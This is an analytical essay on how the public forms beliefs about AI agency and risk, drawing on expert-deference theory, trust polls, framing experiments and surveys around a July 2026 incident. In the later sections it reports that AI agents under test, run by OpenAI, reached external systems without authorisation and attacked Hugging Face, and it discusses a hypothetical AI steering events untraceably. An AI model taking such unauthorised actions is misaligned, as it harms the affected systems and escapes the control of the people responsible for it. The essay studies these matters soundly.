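Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. If a woman who is a good judge of engineers always repeats what one engineer says, her choice seems to be a reason to trust that engineer. The man in the example has nothing to learn from this because he already knows how reliable the first expert is. People seldom know that outside such examples, so they may have a reason to pay attention to whom others choose to follow.

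### Whom people trust about AI

If lay people defer to others about AI, they may not defer to experts. *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) reports an online poll of about 1,000 people in each of five countries, which the communications firm Edelman carried out in October 2025. In the United States, 78% trusted "someone like me" to tell the truth about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. About as many trusted friends and family, and fewer trusted experts, chief executives or government leaders. Across the poll, according to Fortune (2025), people trusted "someone like me" about twice as much as a chief executive or a government leader.

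People can trust their friends to tell the truth without thinking those friends know much. A friend can honestly say whether a chatbot helped with a tax form, and many respondents may have been thinking of truths like that. Friends probably repeat what they have heard from the same news and videos about whether AI could have its own goals, so agreement among ten of them may be little better as evidence than one friend's opinion.

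The preference for people close by extends beyond AI. Axios' *Global trust data finds our shared reality is collapsing* (2026) describes another Edelman survey, of more than 37,500 people in 28 countries. Over five years, trust in national government leaders fell by 16 points and trust in major news organisations by 11, while trust in neighbours, family and friends rose by 11. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found a similar preference among Americans asked who could be trusted to use AI responsibly. More people trusted their family and friends than distrusted them, while distrust of AI companies exceeded trust by 14 points. But that question is about conduct, and someone who thinks a company will misuse AI might also think that nobody understands AI better than that company does.

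A survey of American adults by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) provides weak evidence against the idea that lay people defer to scientists about AI. It found that Democrats and Republicans differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, but that AI was not a polarised issue. If people simply adopted scientists' opinions of AI, the party with more trust in scientists should hold noticeably different views of it. The evidence is weak because scientists disagree about AI, so people who trust them could have adopted different views.

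### Hearing an expert's case

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could drive humanity extinct, and then Kestin raised counterarguments and common questions. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them. The newcomers also gained the most confidence, 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group.

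People who have heard an argument before have already taken it into account, so newcomers should change their minds more even if everybody weighs the arguments independently. The result therefore doesn't show that novices deferred to the speaker while experts thought for themselves, although it looks that way. The audience also got Soares's arguments and his standing as an expert at the same time, so nobody can tell which of them changed people's minds. There was no comparison group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The question was also about danger, and a person can change their mind about that without changing their mind about agency.

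To separate the influence of an argument from that of the speaker's expertise, researchers could show people the claim that AI will one day have its own goals, and randomly vary whether it comes with an argument and whether the speaker is an AI expert. If attributing the claim to an expert changed people's answers as much without the argument as with it, they would be deferring to the expert. Another group could hear two experts disagree, which should leave them unsure on Hardwig's account. Chen and colleagues' videos all had the same narrator, so they can't show whether it matters who is speaking.

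### Films and novels

Films evidently come to mind when people think about the risks of AI, since many of Pew's respondents mentioned them, but the films may not have caused anyone's beliefs. Somebody who already worries about AI might mention *The Terminator* because it is so well known. The AIMS survey can't show whether films affect beliefs, because its measure of exposure to AI did not separate films from news.

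Taking a belief from a film isn't reasonable deference in Hardwig's sense. A screenwriter doesn't claim to have investigated whether machines will turn on people, and chooses the plot because it makes a good story. Seeing many such films shouldn't count for much either, because film-makers borrow from one another and so their films aren't independent evidence.

Fiction can also make AI agency harder to believe. The LessWrong author describes an AI that steers the world through many small influences, so that nobody can trace the outcome back to it, and says people dismiss this possibility because it sounds like science fiction. The same film could therefore lead one viewer to picture AI as an agent and another to dismiss the idea. A survey comparing people who had seen many such films with people who had seen few might find no average difference in their views, even if the films had influenced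 most viewers.

### The case against appeals to authority

The LessWrong author doesn't want people to accept the dangers of AI on trust, and thinks that pointing to worried leading researchers or heads of AI companies is a poor way to help people understand for themselves why the problem is real. Anyone who might help to solve the problem has to understand what it actually is, which involves examining their own assumptions about machines and minds. The author also fears that the field keeps only newcomers who already share its assumptions. In Goldman's terms, this would make its members less independent of one another, so their agreement would be weaker evidence.

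A well-known appeal of this kind is the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in May 2023, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, but it gave no argument. In a national poll two months later, which Kestin and Soares cite, 70% of American voters agreed with the statement. The signatures may not have influenced them, since people could agree without knowing who had signed.

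The best reply to the author is that even experts take most of what they know from other people. Hardwig describes a physics experiment from the early 1980s that measured how long certain particles last. About 50 physicists collected the data, and groups in different places examined 300,000 events to find the 47 they needed. The article had 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't have known how the team arrived at a given number. They were all experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result had required it. Physicists who refused to rely on testimony could not have done the experiment. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a response to Goldman, likewise calls it extremely unpromising for novices to try to settle an expert dispute by judging the issue themselves.

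How much this reply matters depends on whom the advocates are trying to reach. The author is thinking partly of future researchers, who will need a model of the problem to work on it, though they too will have to take most of the surrounding science on trust. Voters can manage with less understanding. Still, an appeal to authority is a weak argument about AI agency because both sides have authorities to cite, a reason Hardwig himself would accept. A person who believes in AI agency only because Bengio does will have little to say to a friend who cites Narayanan.

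### Telling deference from independent judgement

To find out whether people are deferring, interviewers could start by asking for their reasons. Somebody who is deferring might say that the people who build AI hold the same view, while somebody with their own mental model might mention what a system did when its first plan failed. But people can borrow reasons along with conclusions, or make them up when asked. Interviewers could learn more by describing an unfamiliar system, asking whether it has goals of its own, and asking what would change the answer. A person who had only memorised somebody else's argument would probably find these questions difficult.

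Another possible sign is how stable a belief is. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 1,241 American adults who answered the same questions in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. Their answers about AI's impact on the country over the next ten years correlated at 0.64 between the two surveys. That is fairly stable, given that the correlation for how often people had used AI in the past month was only 0.66. Their answers about new data centres in their area were less stable (0.55), and opposition to them rose from 49% to 61% of the public.

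None of these questions was about agency, and the stability of people's answers is not clear evidence of whether they defer to others. People who defer to a source whose views never change will have very stable beliefs, while people who think for themselves may change their minds when they see a new kind of AI system. Someone with no real opinion may also give unstable answers, picking a different option each time.

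The clearest test of deference is whether people change their views when an expert they trust does. Researchers could ask people what they believe about AI agency and which experts they trust, then tell them, truthfully, that one of those experts has changed position, without at first saying why. People who had deferred to that expert should adopt the new position, whether it is closer to the agent view or further from it. People who rely on their own understanding of AI should shift less, though probably still somewhat, since a good expert's change of mind is evidence for them too. The researchers would then reveal the expert's reasons. People who judge for themselves should respond to how good the reasons are, while those who defer should hardly shift any further, because they have already followed the expert.

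## How beliefs about agency shape the perception of risk

People who think of AI as a passive tool naturally look for danger in the person using it. The observer who held informal conversations about AI risk found that listeners confidently dismissed the idea of agentic systems and focused instead on the risk that bad actors would misuse clever but limited software. The observer thought this was because misuse was easier to picture. Listeners may also have concluded that the danger is misuse because they believed AI is a tool. That is a bad argument, even if misuse turns out to be the greatest danger.

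### From "it is a tool" to "the danger is misuse"

The argument has two premises:

1. AI systems are tools, so they act only when and how a person uses them.
2. A tool does harm only when somebody uses it for a bad purpose.
3. So the danger from AI is misuse.

The second premise is false even for simple tools, since a ladder can slip under a careful roofer. If a hospital uses a program to decide which patients can safely wait, and the program has learned from poor records, it might send home people who need a bed even though nobody meant any harm. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) counts the reproduction of social biases in decisions among the dangers of today's AI, and this doesn't require bad intent either.

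A tool can also hurt people when it works perfectly and its owner breaks no law. An employer who replaces ten clerks with a program is using it for its intended purpose. Catching criminals would not help these clerks or the patients. Broadening "misuse" to include carelessness and every use that leaves anyone worse off would change what the listeners meant by their conclusion.

People can lose control even to systems that nobody regards as agents. The observer found this harder to explain to listeners than misuse, but still possible. Suppose every bank in a country approves loans with similar software. Each manager dislikes some of its decisions, but a bank that went back to human judgement would be slower and lose customers. After twenty years, no one at any of the banks knows how to assess a borrower without the software. It has no aims and has never resisted anybody, but this is still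 a passive loss of control, because the managers can't get rid of it unless they all act together.

The first premise is usually about today's AI systems, while the conclusion is often about the dangers of the next few decades. The word "tool" is also ambiguous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were probably pursuing a goal that people had given them, so someone could call them tools with no aims of their own. But OpenAI had not asked for the attack. A system can therefore act against the wishes of the people responsible for it even if its only aims are the ones they gave it.

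The argument is partly right. If a system acts only when and how a person directs it, it can't work against people by itself, which rules out one kind of danger. A better reason to put misuse first is that criminals already exist, while AI systems with aims of their own may never exist. Because that reason is about probability, someone who thinks AI could become an agent can accept it too.

### Agents that nobody fears

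Being an agent wouldn't make AI dangerous in itself either. People are surrounded by agents they don't fear, such as colleagues and guide dogs. The metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected became warmer as they became more human-like. Someone who thinks that a chatbot plans ahead and wants to help may be less afraid of it than someone who pictures a faceless machine, though neither picture is a good guide to what the system will do.

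People who see AI systems as agents still have reason to worry about criminals using them. A thief with an ordinary tool has to carry out each step of the theft himself, but he could give an agent the goal and leave the steps to it. More agentic systems could therefore increase misuse risk as well as loss-of-control risk.

People's fear of an AI system may depend more on whether they think they could stop it than on whether they think it has goals. Field's safety researchers stood out more for doubting that AI could be switched off than for their views on its drives. People can also welcome an agent's help while refusing it authority. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports on an online survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026. Its title describes an attitude that most people would also take toward a capable junior employee.

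### What Americans worry about most

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of American adults released on 30 September, is the most direct comparison of misuse with loss of control. Asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and 12% gave no opinion.

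Respondents had to choose one worry, so the question shows which worry was larger, not how many people had both. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. At least 25% of the sample must have had that concern and still chosen human misuse. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September, in which people could express each worry separately. Most were worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more were worried that people would use it to harm others. Because both groups were majorities, at least some respondents had both worries.

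Misuse came first, which fits the observer's report. The results fit less well with the claim that most people cannot take agentic systems seriously, because a third of Americans ranked harm by autonomous agents above harm by people. The question's wording may have raised that share, since it presupposed that AI agents can be autonomous. Someone who thought AI was only a tool had to choose misuse, volunteer an unlisted answer, or decline to answer.

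An October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos covered more kinds of harm. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the share of Americans who saw a "high risk" of each:

| Possible result of the growth of AI | Saw a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% |
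| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Few of these risks clearly belong to either the tool view or the agent view. "AI hacking" could mean a criminal using AI to break into a bank, or an AI system breaking in by itself. A person might expect extinction from a terrorist with an AI-designed disease or from a system that nobody can turn off. Job losses and inequality could follow from tools that work as their owners intend. The risk in the third row comes closest to passive loss of control, and nearly twice as many people saw a high risk of it as of extinction. Many Americans evidently accept that people could lose power over their own lives to something that needn't have aims.

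The five risks don't include accidents, such as a program recommending the wrong dose of a drug, so the poll can't show whether people worry about accidents more than misuse. To compare causes of harm fairly, it would need at least one risk for each cause, all equally severe. Otherwise people may rank extinction below hacking because it seems less likely, whatever they think would cause it.

Wording probably explains much of the gap between the 33% who saw a high risk of extinction and the 73% who were concerned about human survival. A person can be somewhat concerned about something that "could potentially" happen while thinking it unlikely. But 33% is still a large share, about the same as the 34% who saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier.

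Jobs come near the top in other polls too. In March 2026, Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults by phone. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports that 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, while 7% expected it to increase them. A slight majority opposed letting the military use AI to select targets, with 36% in favour. This is opposition to officers using AI as its makers designed it, rather than a fear of criminals or of AI escaping.

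In an Associated Press-NORC poll from October, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About as many wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority, but only about half gave the same importance to technological innovation. People can want AI under human control without thinking it is an agent, just as they want human control of nuclear power stations without thinking those have goals.

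Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted alongside the poll, mixed these worries and might well have struggled to say whether he was worried about a tool or an agent. He said his main concern was losing his job, and imagined driverless trucks running on the motorway day and night. He then brought up *The Terminator*, and said he didn't know where AI would end up and couldn't do anything to control it.

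### Easier to picture

The observer thought misuse appealed to people because it is a more concrete story. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) give a similar explanation for why warnings about extinction have not led to lasting public action. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, misjudge compounding growth and cannot see themselves in the story. They think concern rises when messages describe more familiar harms, such as lost work, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that the results support this. Because they want to mobilise the public, they looked for the harms that move people, which may not be the ones most likely to affect them.

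Their contrast is between near and distant harms, which is different from the contrast between tools and agents. Job losses are near, but nobody has to misuse anything for them to happen. A story about misuse can be distant, as when a future dictator uses AI to watch everyone. A story about an agent can be close to home:

- A woman asks her AI assistant to tidy her inbox, and it deletes the tax records she needs on Monday.
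- A thief tricks the same woman into installing an AI program, and tells it to delete her tax records unless she pays.

The harm is equally easy to imagine in both stories. If listeners turn to misuse only because it is concrete, the first story should worry them about as much as the second. If they believe software can't act by itself, they should find the first story odd or put it down to a bug. Telling both stories to the observer's listeners could therefore show whether they lacked a vivid example or had a belief that ruled the example out.

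Some listeners may have faced both obstacles. The observer's example, an AI whose influence nobody can trace, is especially hard to picture because it depends on nobody noticing anything.

### Whether warnings about extinction crowd out other worries

Critics of warnings about extinction say that talk of future machines escaping human control distracts people from the harm AI does now, and that this suits technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether such talk distracts people in three experiments with 10,800 participants recruited through Prolific. The first had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

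Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short opening texts, about either existential threats, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened.

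This table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average ratings compared with the control group:

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | -0.42* | +0.11* |

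The asterisks mark results that were not statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so many that a few would look significant by chance. Five headlines were enough to make AI seem more capable of catastrophe, but they did not consistently make immediate harms seem less serious.

The best evidence for distraction is the drop of 0.42 in May, which only just missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The drop did not reappear in June, in a larger sample. The published figures for June imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, which makes a true drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely. But in May each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, and half the sample was British, whereas in June Americans rated all the statements. Repeating the May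 version would be worthwhile before ruling out a small effect.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, goes beyond rejecting the distraction claim and argues that one worry about AI tends to add to another. The February result supports this, because headlines about extinction also made AI seem more capable of immediate harm. But the effect was smaller in June and no longer significant, so the experiments are better evidence that extinction warnings do not distract from other worries than that they add to them.

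Participants gave these ratings right after reading a few headlines, and an experiment on individual readers can't test how years of coverage of extinction would affect politicians and newspapers. Because politicians have limited time and newspapers have limited space, such coverage could still reduce the attention they give other subjects, even if no reader worries less about bias or job losses.

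Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they read. More surprisingly, they rated the impact of an existential catastrophe, if one happened, about the same as that of the immediate harms. Either many of them rated everything highly, or they were not really imagining a catastrophe when they gave their ratings. The second explanation would fit the observer's view that people find such stories hard to keep in mind.

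The experiments don't show how describing AI as a tool or an agent affects perceived risk. The existential headlines described AI systems escaping human control, which suggests an agent, but also extinction, which is frightening in itself. The headlines about immediate harms covered both deliberate misuse, such as deepfake pornography, and unintended bias.

### Does the agent view cause concern?

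Field's experts who expected uncontrollable agents tended to be more worried about catastrophe. The obvious explanation is that this expectation leads to worry, but the worry could also come first. A person already frightened by news about AI may start to describe it as wanting things. Both beliefs could also come from the same source, such as a book arguing that AI systems will become agents and kill everyone.

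A survey that measures agency attribution and fear in the same people at one time cannot separate these explanations, however large its sample. Following the same people for a year would help a little, because researchers could see which tended to change first. Randomly assigning people to different descriptions of AI is better, but a description can affect attitudes to AI without changing beliefs about its mind, as two of Chen and colleagues' videos did.

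If an experiment calls AI a "tool" for one group and an "agent" for another, and the second group worries more, the reason may be that the word "agent" sounds more powerful or brings spies to mind. To attribute the extra worry to beliefs about agency, the researchers would have to check that the labels changed those beliefs and that the change accounted for the worry.

A cleaner experiment could use the two stories about tax records. Everyone would read about the same loss, but half would read that a thief ordered it, and half that the AI system chose it as a way to complete a harmless task. The researchers could then ask how worried people were, whom they blamed and which laws they wanted. If the second story made people more worried about AI in general, that would be evidence that agency matters apart from the size of the harm. People might instead find the thief more frightening because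 he intended the harm.

### Before and after the attack of July 2026

More than once in 2026, AI agents under test reached external computer systems without authorisation. One of these cases, the attack on Hugging Face, gave the public a concrete story about agents. If Americans had doubted AI agency mainly because they lacked an example, their opinions should have changed.

The best comparison is between Quinnipiac's polls from before and after July. In March, 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, 53% did. The difference is smaller than the March poll's margin of error alone (3.3 points), so opinion did not measurably change. The share had risen much more before then, by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026.

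Comparing results with only one earlier year can be misleading. In a similar survey that Gallup runs with Bentley University (Gallup, 2026), the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, but it had been 40% in 2023. Gallup's percentages are lower than Quinnipiac's partly because people could also say that AI did equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did.

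Other polls suggest that worry was growing in September. In a survey from 18 to 21 September, covered in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. YouGov and Quinnipiac could both be right. A woman who uses a chatbot for recipes might hear about the attack and worry much more about what AI will do to the world, without expecting it to do any more harm in her daily life. Quinnipiac's repeated question would not detect this change because it asks about daily life.

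The question about misuse and autonomous agents would be much more useful, but the September release gives no earlier figure for it. Without one, we can't tell whether the 33% who chose autonomous agents was a rise from March, or whether the attack changed people's answers at all. The CBS News surveys don't show a trend in beliefs about agency either, because the May survey asked about jobs, government policy and companies' motives, while the September survey asked about AI acting on its own.

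Even a clear rise would not show that the attack caused it. Between July and October, the leaders of AI companies also called for a slower pace of development, and President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax". Data centres became an issue in the midterm elections. Quinnipiac introduced its results as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", so people had heard the warnings along with the news.

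Party loyalty may also affect how people react to such news. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Democrats have no obvious reason to understand language models differently from Republicans, but some people in each party may be following politicians they trust. If so, the attack could have raised concern more in one party than in the other. Majorities of both parties still wanted the government to keep AI under human control.

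The Rutgers survey ran from 5 July to 1 August, and news of the attack broke during that period. It could provide a better test than any pair of polls, because researchers could compare people who answered before the news with people who answered after it. Both groups were recruited in the same way and answered the same questions from the same survey company, and much of the political argument came later. But people who answer a survey in its first week may differ from those who answer in its fourth, and many in the later group would not have heard the news yet, so a small effect would be easy to miss.

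### Who gets the blame

Both "tool" and "agent" have critics who think the word misleads the public. Timaite and Castelle, like Margaryan, worry that calling AI an "agent" takes attention away from the companies behind it. The observer worries about "tool" because people who are sure that AI is passive don't even consider the hypothesis that a system is steering events, so they never look at the evidence for or against it.

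Belief in AI agents probably does not lead people to excuse companies. If it did, those most afraid of agents should be the least interested in regulating the people who build them, which the Quinnipiac results make unlikely. In that sample, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. If the other 14% were all among the 33% who worried most about autonomous agents, more than half of that group would still want companies to meet the standards.

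Americans don't seem inclined to give AI companies the benefit of the doubt in any case. Seventy-four percent told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. In May, before the attack, CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reported that large majorities of 2,064 adults thought companies were encouraging the use of AI to gain power for themselves and to replace workers. Smaller majorities thought the companies wanted to advance science and medicine or to simplify people's tasks. These polls don't show how people would divide the blame for a particular accident, and a jury might be more willing to excuse a company if its lawyer described the system as acting alone.

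Calling an AI system a tool can also help a company avoid blame when someone else was using it, because the word implies that the user is responsible for what happened. For a chatbot with millions of users, that is the customer. In the Hugging Face attack, it would be OpenAI, which was running the test, so a company in that position would do better to say that its agents had acted on their own.

Chan and colleagues' comparison with an employer removes the need to choose between "tool" and "agent." A delivery driver chooses his own route, but his employer may still have to pay if he hits a cyclist. A useful account of an AI incident would likewise cover who set the goal, who decided what the system could reach, which steps the system chose itself, and who could have stopped it. Readers could then hold the company responsible for the permissions it gave, while knowing that nobody had told the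 system to attack.
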